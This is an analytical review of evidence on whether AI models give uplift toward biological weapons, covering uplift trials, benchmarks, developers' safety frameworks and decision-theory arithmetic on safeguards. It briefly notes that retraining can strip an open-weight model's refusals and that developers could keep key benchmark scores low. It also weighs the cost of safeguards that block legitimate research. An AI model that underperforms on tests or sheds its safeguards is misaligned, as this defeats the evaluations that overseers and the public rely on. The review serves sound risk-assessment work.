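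Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed tiered access, in which the public gets enough detail to interpret a study while vetted reviewers see the sensitive parts. They also proposed a shared library of tasks, so different teams' trials would be comparable. Paskov and colleagues warn that such a library could lead everyone to favour what is easy to measure.

Anyone can re-examine a theoretical argument without permission or a laboratory, whether by checking Sandbrink's reasoning about Aum Shinrikyo or by putting different numbers into Righetti's risk model. But these arguments produce no result that others can reproduce. A second reader who reaches the same conclusion may share the first one's assumptions, and if they disagree, neither can run the case again to see who is right.

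### Using trials to find out which benchmarks matter

Trials are more realistic and benchmarks are easier to repeat, so Götting and Righetti both want to connect them. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are reliable, and using benchmarks for models released in between. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse.

In his SecureBio essay, Götting uses the term "correlates of uplift" for benchmarks that predict how much a model helps people. He takes the idea from vaccine research, where scientists look for something easy to measure in the blood that predicts whether a vaccine protects people, so that they can estimate protection without waiting to see who falls ill. Similarly, if a trial showed that people did better with models that scored well on a particular benchmark, evaluators could use that benchmark to estimate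 a new model's uplift at perhaps a tenth of the cost.

Researchers would need detailed records of what people asked, what the model answered, what people did next, and where they failed. Researchers could then match each failure to a benchmark that tests the same ability. If one model led people into a common mistake and another helped them avoid it, the second should score higher on that benchmark. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would make the matching easier. SecureBio and RAND took a first step by reanalyzing the Active Site conversations. Zhang and colleagues' study has scores on the same computer tasks for models alone and for novices using them.

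A case-by-case match can show that a newer model no longer makes a certain mistake. Predicting uplift from a score takes more data, because researchers need uplift figures for several models, and so far there is one large laboratory trial. Its participants could switch freely between models, and better users may have preferred certain ones, so even comparisons within the trial are unreliable.

Chance could also obscure a real correlation between benchmark scores and uplift for years. Suppose every trial measures uplift about as imprecisely as Active Site's did, and the true differences between models are about as large as that imprecision. Half of the variation in measured uplift would then be noise, so even a benchmark that tracked true uplift perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with measured uplift. Researchers would have roughly a one in four chance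 of finding a statistically significant correlation after five trials, and nearly a two in three chance after ten. At two trials a year, ten trials would take five years.

Benchmark scores could also correlate with uplift simply because both rise over time. In that case, almost any benchmark would seem to predict uplift, and so would a model's release date. To find out which benchmarks are informative, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with different strengths in the same trial. Even then, the correlation might disappear once companies knew which benchmark mattered, because they would have a reason to keep that score low. It might also hold only for beginners doing the tasks in the trial.

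Despite these problems, the kind of benchmark that Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, based on the results of human participants in a trial, should be a better guide than today's tests, even if nobody can convert its score into a precise uplift figure.

### What nobody can test at an acceptable price or risk

Some questions would cost too much even with an ideal design. The number of people a trial needs rises steeply when success is rare. For a one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, a rough formula is:

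people per group ≈ 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Active Site would have needed about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate. At its average cost of $12,400 per participant, that would have cost about $6 million. Detecting a doubling on a harder task, one that only 1% of people complete without AI, would take about 1,800 people per group and cost about $45 million. These dollar estimates are probably too high because many costs are fixed, but that doesn't change the number of people needed.

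AI help to experts designing new threats is the hardest kind to test. Righetti's METR post lists the obstacles: expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs much stricter oversight. Nobody could recruit 1,800 teams of virologists, and a trial couldn't recruit real attackers. Volunteers working on a harmless project may not have an attacker's motives or patience.

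Success is harder to define for a new design than for a known virus. A laboratory can check whether a beginner has made a known harmless virus by comparing it with the expected result, but a new design has no expected result. Making the design to see whether it works could create the threat being tested for, as is also true of the output of biological design tools.

Experiments with harmless stand-ins can answer part of the question. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Cloning was also the task on which Active Site's beginners, some of whom used GPT-5 near the end, did no better with AI. The comparison is loose, but it fits Hong and colleagues' suggestion that trained researchers get more from AI than beginners do. If so, a trial of beginners may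 badly underestimate what experts could gain. But improving a standard procedure is very different from inventing a new threat, so the result doesn't show how much AI would help with the latter.

Argument and expert judgement therefore remain the main evidence about new threats. Judgement can be tested to some extent. Parry and colleagues compared forecasts with the Active Site results, though those forecasts were about beginners. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, because the methods will need several rounds of improvement.

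Even with better trials, assessing the most capable groups would require theoretical argument. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help states and similarly equipped organisations less in relative terms, because they can already do so much without it, but a modest gain could matter more when added to specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. An uplift of 1.1 times would look negligible in a trial, but its importance to a state programme depends on what the programme could already do, which outsiders can only infer.

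## What evidence have AI developers and governments acted on?

AI developers have had to decide how to release their models without waiting for better trials. Many have written safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities in advance and commit the company to stronger precautions when a model has them. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every leading developer's framework mentioned biological risk by July of that year. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI tracks whether a model makes it easier to create or use biological and chemical weapons.

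The companies' thresholds have different names but similar meanings. As Ho and Berg explain, Anthropic's "CBRN-3" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "CCL-1" all describe a model that gives meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. Anthropic's "CBRN-4" and OpenAI's "Critical" describe a model that helps well-resourced experts.

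When developers of closed models have strengthened their biological safeguards, they have mostly said only that they could not rule out that a model was over a threshold. This is a weaker claim than saying that tests have shown the model to be over it.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, including better security against theft of the model and classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, kept the ordinary protections. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch the first real test of a 2023 policy in which Anthropic pledged to hold back certain models until it had adequate safety measures.

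The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had ruled it out for every earlier model. It didn't claim that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of steps. The internet-only group averaged 25%. People with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, 1.70 times as high, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times as high. Every participant still made critical errors.

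In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

A rough calculation supports that judgement. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around both the 25% and the 63% averages. If, on the most favourable reading, this is the standard deviation among about nine people, the standard error of each average is about 4.3 points. The true uplift could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6, with roughly a 30% chance that it exceeded the 2.8 threshold. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the measured uplift would have exceeded that threshold.

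### Five times 25%

Ho and Berg noticed that the upper threshold, five times the internet group's 25%, was 125%, which nobody could have reached if the highest possible score was 100%. They acknowledged that the marking scheme might go above 100%, but Anthropic had not published the scheme or said what its maximum was.

Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the score with AI. On that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold uplift, and Opus 4 scored 0.6. If it meant the plain difference between the groups' scores, the AI group would have needed to score 105%. A fivefold uplift and an 80-point difference do agree if the internet group scores 20%, because a perfect plan would then meet both exactly. Perhaps Anthropic chose the numbers with a baseline like that in mind.

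The objection doesn't undermine the decision, which depended on the lower threshold of 2.8. A score of 70% was possible and would have reached it. But the objection shows that the trial could hardly have established danger by Anthropic's own standard. With a 25% baseline and a maximum score of 100%, the largest uplift it could measure was fourfold, so the only possible results were "acceptable" and "uncertain".

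That September, Anthropic published a longer defence of its approach, which repeated the trial's results without addressing the objection. Anthropic's later trials with experts used a threshold of 2, which can be reached as long as the comparison group scores no more than 50%.

### From marks on a plan to a risk

Anthropic admitted it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. It said its best estimates came from a probabilistic model of the chance of completing the whole process with and without AI. The model sounds similar to Righetti's risk model, but Anthropic's system card gives neither the inputs nor the calculation. Ho and Berg could not tell where the uplift thresholds came from.

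The missing step matters because the same marks can imply very different risks. For example, suppose a plan needs five independent parts, and the average mark is the chance of getting each part right. The chance of getting the whole plan right would be 0.1% for the internet group (0.25⁵) and 10% for people with Opus 4 (0.63⁵). A 2.5-fold uplift in marks would then be a hundredfold uplift in workable plans. In the trial itself, however, every plan had a critical failure, with or without AI, so none counted as workable.

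Anthropic measures a model's contribution against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so a series of small improvements won't be missed just because each model is only slightly better than the one before.

### What else counted

Anthropic also cited several tests of the models themselves. Two were long virology tasks in which the model had to plan much of the work of obtaining a virus. The scores below are for five attempts.

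| Evidence | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

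These results are mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task but not on the other. It scored slightly lower on the weapons questions than two earlier Claude models, though Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. Sonnet 4 fell in the uncertain zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rule required more evaluation, yet Anthropic kept it under the ordinary protections. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic evidently used the thresholds as guides and made an overall judgement.

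People who tried to get dangerous help from the models also influenced that judgement. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. One team at Anthropic then wrote up the evidence, another criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the final decision.

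The tests may have mattered less than this process suggests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they became essential and expected to need practice. It also said that it might return Opus 4 to the ordinary protections if further testing showed that these were enough, so the evidence only had to support a reversible precaution.

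Anthropic had little laboratory evidence at the time. It had run a pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think. The hint was weak because success at basic procedures is little evidence of success at harder ones. In the Active Site trial, the internet group did far better at cell culture than at the other core tasks.

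### OpenAI and Google

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology. The company called this a precaution, so it too was acting on a danger it could not rule out.

OpenAI had less evidence from human uplift trials than Anthropic did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that month, listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4, but Ho and Berg found that only Anthropic explicitly claimed to have run one on its current models. The case for caution about ChatGPT agent therefore depended mainly on what the model could do and on judgements about what this would mean for a user.

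*BioTIER* notes that OpenAI has kept the High rating for later models, including GPT-5.5. A precautionary rating is hard to withdraw because later models are usually at least as capable, so the company would need new evidence that the danger is absent. Models no longer score low on most of the tests that used to provide such evidence.

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold to identify models that may be approaching a critical level. According to *BioTIER*, the company placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. It applied precautionary safeguards to both models. Its position differed from Anthropic's and OpenAI's more in wording than in practice, since all three companies added protections without claiming to have shown that their models were dangerous.

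OpenAI used much firmer language about cyberattacks in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" in cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A cybersecurity test can include carrying out the harmful act on a practice system, but no computer test can include making a virus, which is one reason companies seldom claim to have shown a biological danger.

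### Known weapons and novel ones

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. *BioTIER* associates CB-1 with people who have basic technical backgrounds and CB-2 with experts.

Anthropic places its recent models above CB-1 and below CB-2, though its wording about CB-1 is cautious. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it *treats* the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and the protections are the same as for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Recent Claude models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test make it hard to argue that they lack these capabilities. But the Active Site trial found no significant uplift, so the evidence for crossing CB-1 consists mostly of capability evaluations and an argument that this much ability would probably help someone.

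The claim about CB-2 is harder to support, because Anthropic has to argue that the model lacks an ability. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied partly on the model's lack of originality and strategic judgement. There is no agreed passing score for either quality, and no one can run the obvious trial, in which experts would try to make a new weapon with and without AI.

In 2025, Anthropic said with Opus 4 that its models were far from the CBRN-4 threshold, which covered substantial help to state programmes, including the design of novel weapons. Opus 4 could not reliably complete the harder computational biology tasks, and specialists thought it unlikely to help experts much. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic described the equivalent conclusion as "much less clear" than before.

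Anthropic also bases some determinations on comparisons between models. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. It had earlier considered Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and thought that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. With such comparisons, a company doesn't have to build the whole case again for every release, but a mistake about one model can carry over to its successors. How reassuring the comparison with Mythos 5 is depends on how sound the assessment of Mythos 5 was.

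### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, have reached milder conclusions from similar scores, partly because they ask how much a new model adds to what people can already download.

Reflection AI's Beam, released in November 2026, is the clearest example. Despite Beam's high scores on written biology tests, Reflection AI rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company cited Beam's scores relative to those models, its refusals, an outside assessment, and the 20-person planning exercise.

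Reflection AI also cited real-world barriers to misuse and the wide availability of comparable models. Its point about barriers is a first-principles argument, much the same as the one sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley make. The company did not measure those barriers, although it says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

Beam's refusals only weakly support the rating. It refused about 65% of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, the second-highest share of the 13 models. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's own open-weight model, found that someone with the means to retrain a model could remove its refusals without making it less capable. A developer cannot undo such changes once people have downloaded the model.

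To assess that possibility, the OpenAI researchers retrained the model as a determined attacker might, removing its refusals in one version and making it as capable as possible in biology in another. They then compared the retrained models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated High, and with other open-weight models. Overall, the retrained models scored below o3. This worst-case test is better evidence than a test of the original model because it includes some of what could happen after release. But the result is reassuring only if o3 was safe, and o3 had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

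Meta took a narrower approach with its programming model, Code World Model. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) had announced a framework covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and argued that open models were essential to American leadership in technology. The framework's CB1 and CB2 thresholds are easy to confuse with Anthropic's. CB1 concerns medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 concerns high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people.

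In May 2026 Meta rated Code World Model "moderate" because it scored no higher than three other open-weight models on automated tests. Meta did not retrain the model to make it more dangerous, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is reasonable for most individuals, but one expert could retrain the model and share the result with people who lack that skill. Meta said it intended to study this kind of retraining.

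Meta and Reflection AI both included OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, among their comparisons, so OpenAI's decision to release it became part of the case for releasing the next models. If, for example, each new model could be 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one before it and still be judged to add no material risk, ten successive releases would raise the danger by 63%. Anthropic's fixed comparison with the tools of 2023 would detect that rise, but a comparison with whatever is available at each release would not.

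This difference explains much of the gap between the ratings. Only Anthropic is asking how much AI has increased the risk in total, so it could be right to put strong protections on a model with scores similar to Beam's even if Reflection AI is right that Beam adds little to the risk from models already available.

### Governments

Governments have also tested models, though the results have mostly informed decisions made by others. The UK AI Security Institute assessed five language models from major developers in 2024 and found that they answered expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. It did not name the models, so outsiders could not use the result to compare products. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested some of Anthropic's models before release under voluntary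 agreements. Anthropic points out that governments know more than companies about the intentions of potential attackers, the part of the risk that model tests can't measure.

Governments' own measures depend less on test results. The 2025 US AI Action Plan supported government evaluations of models and stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which suppliers check for dangerous sequences. US rules on these orders followed in November 2026. The case for screening rests on the general argument that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed material obstacles that used to protect people. It does not require any particular model to be dangerous, because screening is useful whether or not a customer has consulted a chatbot. Capability evaluations are more useful for deciding how strict screening should be, because they can test how well it stands up to the best models.

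The UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026. General argument can be enough to justify funding research, since uncertainty about how serious a danger is gives a government a reason to study it. The European Union also legislated before it had much test evidence. Its obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and only in February 2026 did SecureBio announce that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations.

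| Decision | Main evidence or argument | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 | Small planning trial, capability evaluations, specialists' judgement | Danger cannot be ruled out |
| OpenAI, July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High | Capability evaluations and judgement | Precaution; danger not shown |
| OpenAI, 2025: release of an open-weight model | Capability evaluations after hostile retraining | Shown to score below o3 overall |
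| Google DeepMind: precautions for Gemini 3 Pro | Company assessment that reached the alert threshold | Below the critical level; precaution |
| Anthropic, 2026: recent Claude models treated as above CB-1 | Mostly capability evaluations | Treated as present; real-world uplift not shown |
| Anthropic, 2026: the same models placed below CB-2 | Judgements of originality and strategy, comparison with earlier models | Judged absent, with less confidence than in 2025 |
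| Meta, May 2026: Code World Model rated "moderate" | Automated comparison with three open-weight models | Unlikely to add to existing risk |
| Reflection AI, November 2026: Beam rated "Limited" | Comparison with open-weight models, 20-person planning exercise, argument about real-world barriers | No material addition to existing risk |
| United States, November 2026: rules on synthetic DNA orders | General argument about access to materials | Does not depend on showing that a model is dangerous |
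| United Kingdom, autumn 2026: AI Biosecurity Lab | General argument can suffice | Does not depend on showing that a model is dangerous |

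## How much evidence should a decision require?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous. Some researchers think policy should rest on better evidence. Others think waiting for it is more dangerous than acting without it.

### The case for rigorous tests first

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue for a high standard of evidence. Their conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They reviewed the public research on two threat models: chatbots that help people find information and plan an attack, and biological design tools that help them make something new. They judged much of the work speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the systems then available posed no immediate risk.

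They found only four studies of chatbots. The most alarming one used three small groups of students and did not compare chatbots with the internet. The others, from RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, made that comparison, but none clearly found a significant uplift. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on all three, so they were not fully independent.

Peppin and colleagues worry that weak evidence will lead policymakers to target the wrong things. For example, some rules apply to models trained with a lot of computing power, but biological design tools need much less than large chatbots do. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole route from a malicious idea to a release, and to pay more attention to models built for biology. They also want policy to support better threat models and tests rather than mandate assessments that lack validity. They still write that dismissing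 the risk "would be irresponsible".

Peppin and colleagues' reading of the studies available in early 2025 was reasonable. But those trials were too small to rule out uplift, so the review better supports the conclusion that the risk was unknown than that it was low. The Active Site trial has since provided some of what they asked for, including a control group and physical laboratory work, though it covered only part of the route to an attack.

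### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence can stop people from ever getting that evidence. One of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Several members of Congress opposed it in an open letter, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

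Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

Legal limits and secrecy also restrict the evidence available in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a study of AI assistance with real weapons work could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless stand-ins. Much of the information about state programmes is also classified. Waiting will therefore not satisfy a standard that requires a direct test of the whole threat model.

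Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it relies on cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, and a list of false alarms would support the opposite conclusion. Second, the tobacco industry was casting doubt on evidence that already existed, while much of the evidence about AI and biological attacks has yet to be collected.

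Bengio and colleagues take neither side, and their report makes no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. That plan depends on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so that people can see the deferred risks coming. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that people will have such warning. They say that evaluations can show the latest point at which someone must act, and that waiting until then may be dangerous.

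### Rules that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. As Casper and colleagues report, the group also called for policies that would help produce the missing evidence: a registry, model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring.

Casper and colleagues criticize the article as too vague about what regulators should do. They add that five of its authors had ties to AI or technology companies that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The two sides are also closer than this dispute suggests, because Casper and Bommasani both co-authored Peppin's review.

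In their proposal, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do ("substantive" rules) from rules about how they do it ("process" rules). In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a ban, but they think it strengthens the case for nutrition labels, because labels tell people what they are eating.

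They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one. They respond to the objection that such rules would lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence is meant to inform lawmakers' decisions.

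They are less convincing about the downsides. They call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible", which may be true of paperwork but not of every process rule. A law that requires a bad test can make people falsely confident, which is why Peppin and colleagues object to mandating assessments of doubtful validity.

So the two sides could agree on a rule that requires good tests and publishes the results. They would still disagree about burdensome measures to take in the meantime, such as filters that block biology questions. Neither side says how much evidence would justify such measures.

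### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule from decision theory gives an answer. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of danger × harm averted if the danger is real > cost of the precaution

Dividing both sides by the harm averted gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ harm averted if the danger is real

In the earlier example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million a year and avert an average of $1 billion of harm a year if the model is dangerous and none if it isn't. The threshold is then 50/1,000, or 5%. All these numbers are illustrative.

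If the model has a 20% chance of being harmful, the safeguards avert an expected $200 million of harm a year and cost $50 million. Argument alone can be enough for a decision like this one, so the company should switch them on before it runs any tests, even though it thinks the model is probably harmless.

The threshold is so low because missing safeguards on a dangerous model cost a net $950 million, 19 times the $50 million a year wasted on needless safeguards. Scientists who require a P value below 0.05 are guarding against a different mistake, announcing an effect that doesn't exist, so there is no reason to assume their convention is the right standard for protecting the public.

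An average of $1 billion a year equals 100 deaths a year at $10 million each. In Righetti's risk model, median expected deaths are 12,000 a year higher with substantial AI help than without it, so safeguards would avert $1 billion in harm by preventing less than 1% of that increase. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If attackers could switch to a downloadable model, the safeguards might avert only $200 million a year. The threshold would then rise to 25%, and the company should leave them off.

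One objection is that the 20% is invented. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI because there is no past data to calibrate them. The data is indeed lacking, but a company that does nothing is also betting that the probability is below the 5% threshold. The company needs to know only whether the probability is above or below that threshold, and people who can't agree on a number may still agree on that.

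A company's calculation may also differ from society's. The company pays for the safeguards, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and Bengio and colleagues note that legal liability for harms from AI remains unclear. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold would be 50%. At a probability of 20%, it would expect to save money by leaving the safeguards off, even though society would be better off with them on.

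### What a test is worth

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) advises evaluators to start with the decision that a test will inform, and then choose the threat model, the capability and the threshold. This order matters because even an accurate test has no value for a decision that its result can't change.

The company in the example is already going to act, so a test is useful only if some result would justify not acting. A test could save at most $40 million a year on average, because there is an 80% chance that the $50 million is wasted.

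Suppose the company runs the original benchmark, on which 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones score high. With good elicitation, a low score cuts the probability of danger to 3%, which is below the threshold, so the company can leave the safeguards off. Models score low 33% of the time, so this saves an average of $16.5 million a year across all cases. But in 1% of all cases the model scores low and is dangerous, which costs an average of $10 million a year across all cases. The benchmark is therefore worth $6.5 million a year.

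With poor elicitation, a low score leaves the probability at 16%. The company should keep its safeguards whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If the company trusted a low score and dropped the safeguards, it would save $19 million a year on average but cause $60 million in additional harm.

A trial on people can do better, but only if it is large enough. Suppose it wrongly finds danger in 5% of harmless models (a rate unrelated to the 5% threshold). At 80% power, a common target for studies, 4 models are dangerous for every 76 harmless ones among those with a negative result, so the probability of danger is exactly 5%. Acting and not acting are then equally good, and the trial is worth nothing for this decision. At 90% power, the probability after a negative result falls to 2.6%, and the trial is worth $19 million a year.

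A trial like Active Site's would not be enough, based on Hong and colleagues' estimates of its power. If "dangerous" meant tripling a beginner's odds of finishing, a negative result would leave the company's estimate at 6.6%, just too high to drop the safeguards. If it meant doubling those odds, the estimate would still be 14%.

Suppose someone starts from a probability of 2%. Each year, safeguards would cost $50 million and avert an expected $20 million in harm, so this sceptic should not adopt them, and a test is useful only if it could justify adopting them. The table compares the value of each test for the company, for the sceptic, and for a company whose safeguards also block useful research. Half of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass the harder benchmark.

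| Value of the test, $ million a year (illustrative) | Starts at 20%; safeguards cost 50 | Starts at 2%; safeguards cost 50 | Starts at 20%; safeguards cost 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, good elicitation | 6.5 | 0 | 56 |
| Benchmark, poor elicitation | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Harder benchmark | 0 | 7 | 72 |
| Trial, 80% power | 0 | 13 | 120 |
| Trial, 90% power | 19 | 15 | 136 |

The company and the sceptic value opposite qualities in a benchmark. A high score on the easier benchmark raises the sceptic's estimate only to 3%, too little to be useful, while a pass on the harder one raises it to 17%, which justifies acting. But the harder benchmark is useless to the company, because failing it leaves the probability at 12%. People who agree entirely about a benchmark's properties may therefore disagree about its usefulness only because their initial estimates of the risk differ.

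*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) sets out a formal model of what tests for dangerous capabilities contribute. It treats a test result as a lower bound, which can raise an estimate of an AI system's capabilities but can't lower it. Such a test could be valuable to someone who has not yet taken precautions, but it would be of no use to a company that wants to justify ending them.

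The tests in the table are worth nothing to someone who starts at 60%, because even a negative result from the better trial leaves the probability at 14%, which is still too high to change their decision. They are also worth nothing to a company that would keep its safeguards whatever a trial found, though the trial might still help other people make other decisions.

### When safeguards block useful research

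In the last column of the table, the safeguards also stop $150 million a year of useful research, which brings their total cost to $200 million. Some loss is likely, since much of what could help an attacker also helps people develop medicines. The threshold rises to 20%, which equals the company's initial estimate, so argument alone no longer settles the question and every test, even the badly run benchmark, becomes much more valuable. If the lost research came to $250 million, the threshold would be 30%. The company should then leave the safeguards off unless a test raised its estimate above 30%, and a high score on the easier benchmark would raise it only to 28%.

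This is the best version of the sceptics' case, because it doesn't require them to show that the danger is small. They can accept the 20% and argue that the safeguards cost more than their supporters admit. Developers can therefore narrow the dispute without new evidence about the danger. If a more precise filter halved the $150 million of lost research, the threshold would fall from 20% to 12.5%, and the case for acting would be clear again.

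Published estimates of these losses would therefore be as useful as another benchmark. In his METR post, Righetti mentions the problem of models refusing legitimate scientific questions, but he does not estimate the resulting losses.

### Why the standard depends on the decision

Developing safeguards requires less evidence than switching them on. Righetti argues in the METR post that AI companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. He thinks recent classifiers for dangerous content probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after an alarming result will have to delay its release or go ahead without safeguards. Early use also lets developers find weaknesses and adjust filters to block fewer harmless questions.

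The example supports him even for the sceptic who starts at 2%. Suppose that safeguards take six months to build, and that the sceptic will switch them on if a trial with 90% power finds danger. The trial has a 6.7% chance of finding danger. If it does, having the safeguards ready would avoid six months without protection. This benefit is worth about $7 million on average, after subtracting the cost of running the safeguards. The sceptic should therefore be willing to pay up to that amount to have them ready, even though they should not be switched on yet.

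A company can reverse a decision to switch safeguards on, so it can act first and test afterwards. In the original example, a company that leaves its safeguards off for a year while it waits for a trial loses $150 million on average, far more than the $19 million the better trial is worth. It should run the trial with the safeguards on and remove them if the result is reassuring enough. Righetti accepts testing first in some cases. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards later.

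A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the chance to respond to later evidence by withdrawing the model. Bengio and colleagues note that websites can take an open-weight model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

To estimate the value of that chance in the same example, suppose a model stays in use for five years and a trial with 90% power reports after the first year. The sceptic who starts at 2% would leave safeguards off a closed model for that year and then follow the result. The trial is worth about $15 million in each of the remaining four years, or $59 million in total. If the sceptic had released the weights, the trial would be worth nothing for this model. The benefits of an open release would therefore have to exceed the sum of the expected harm and that $59 million.

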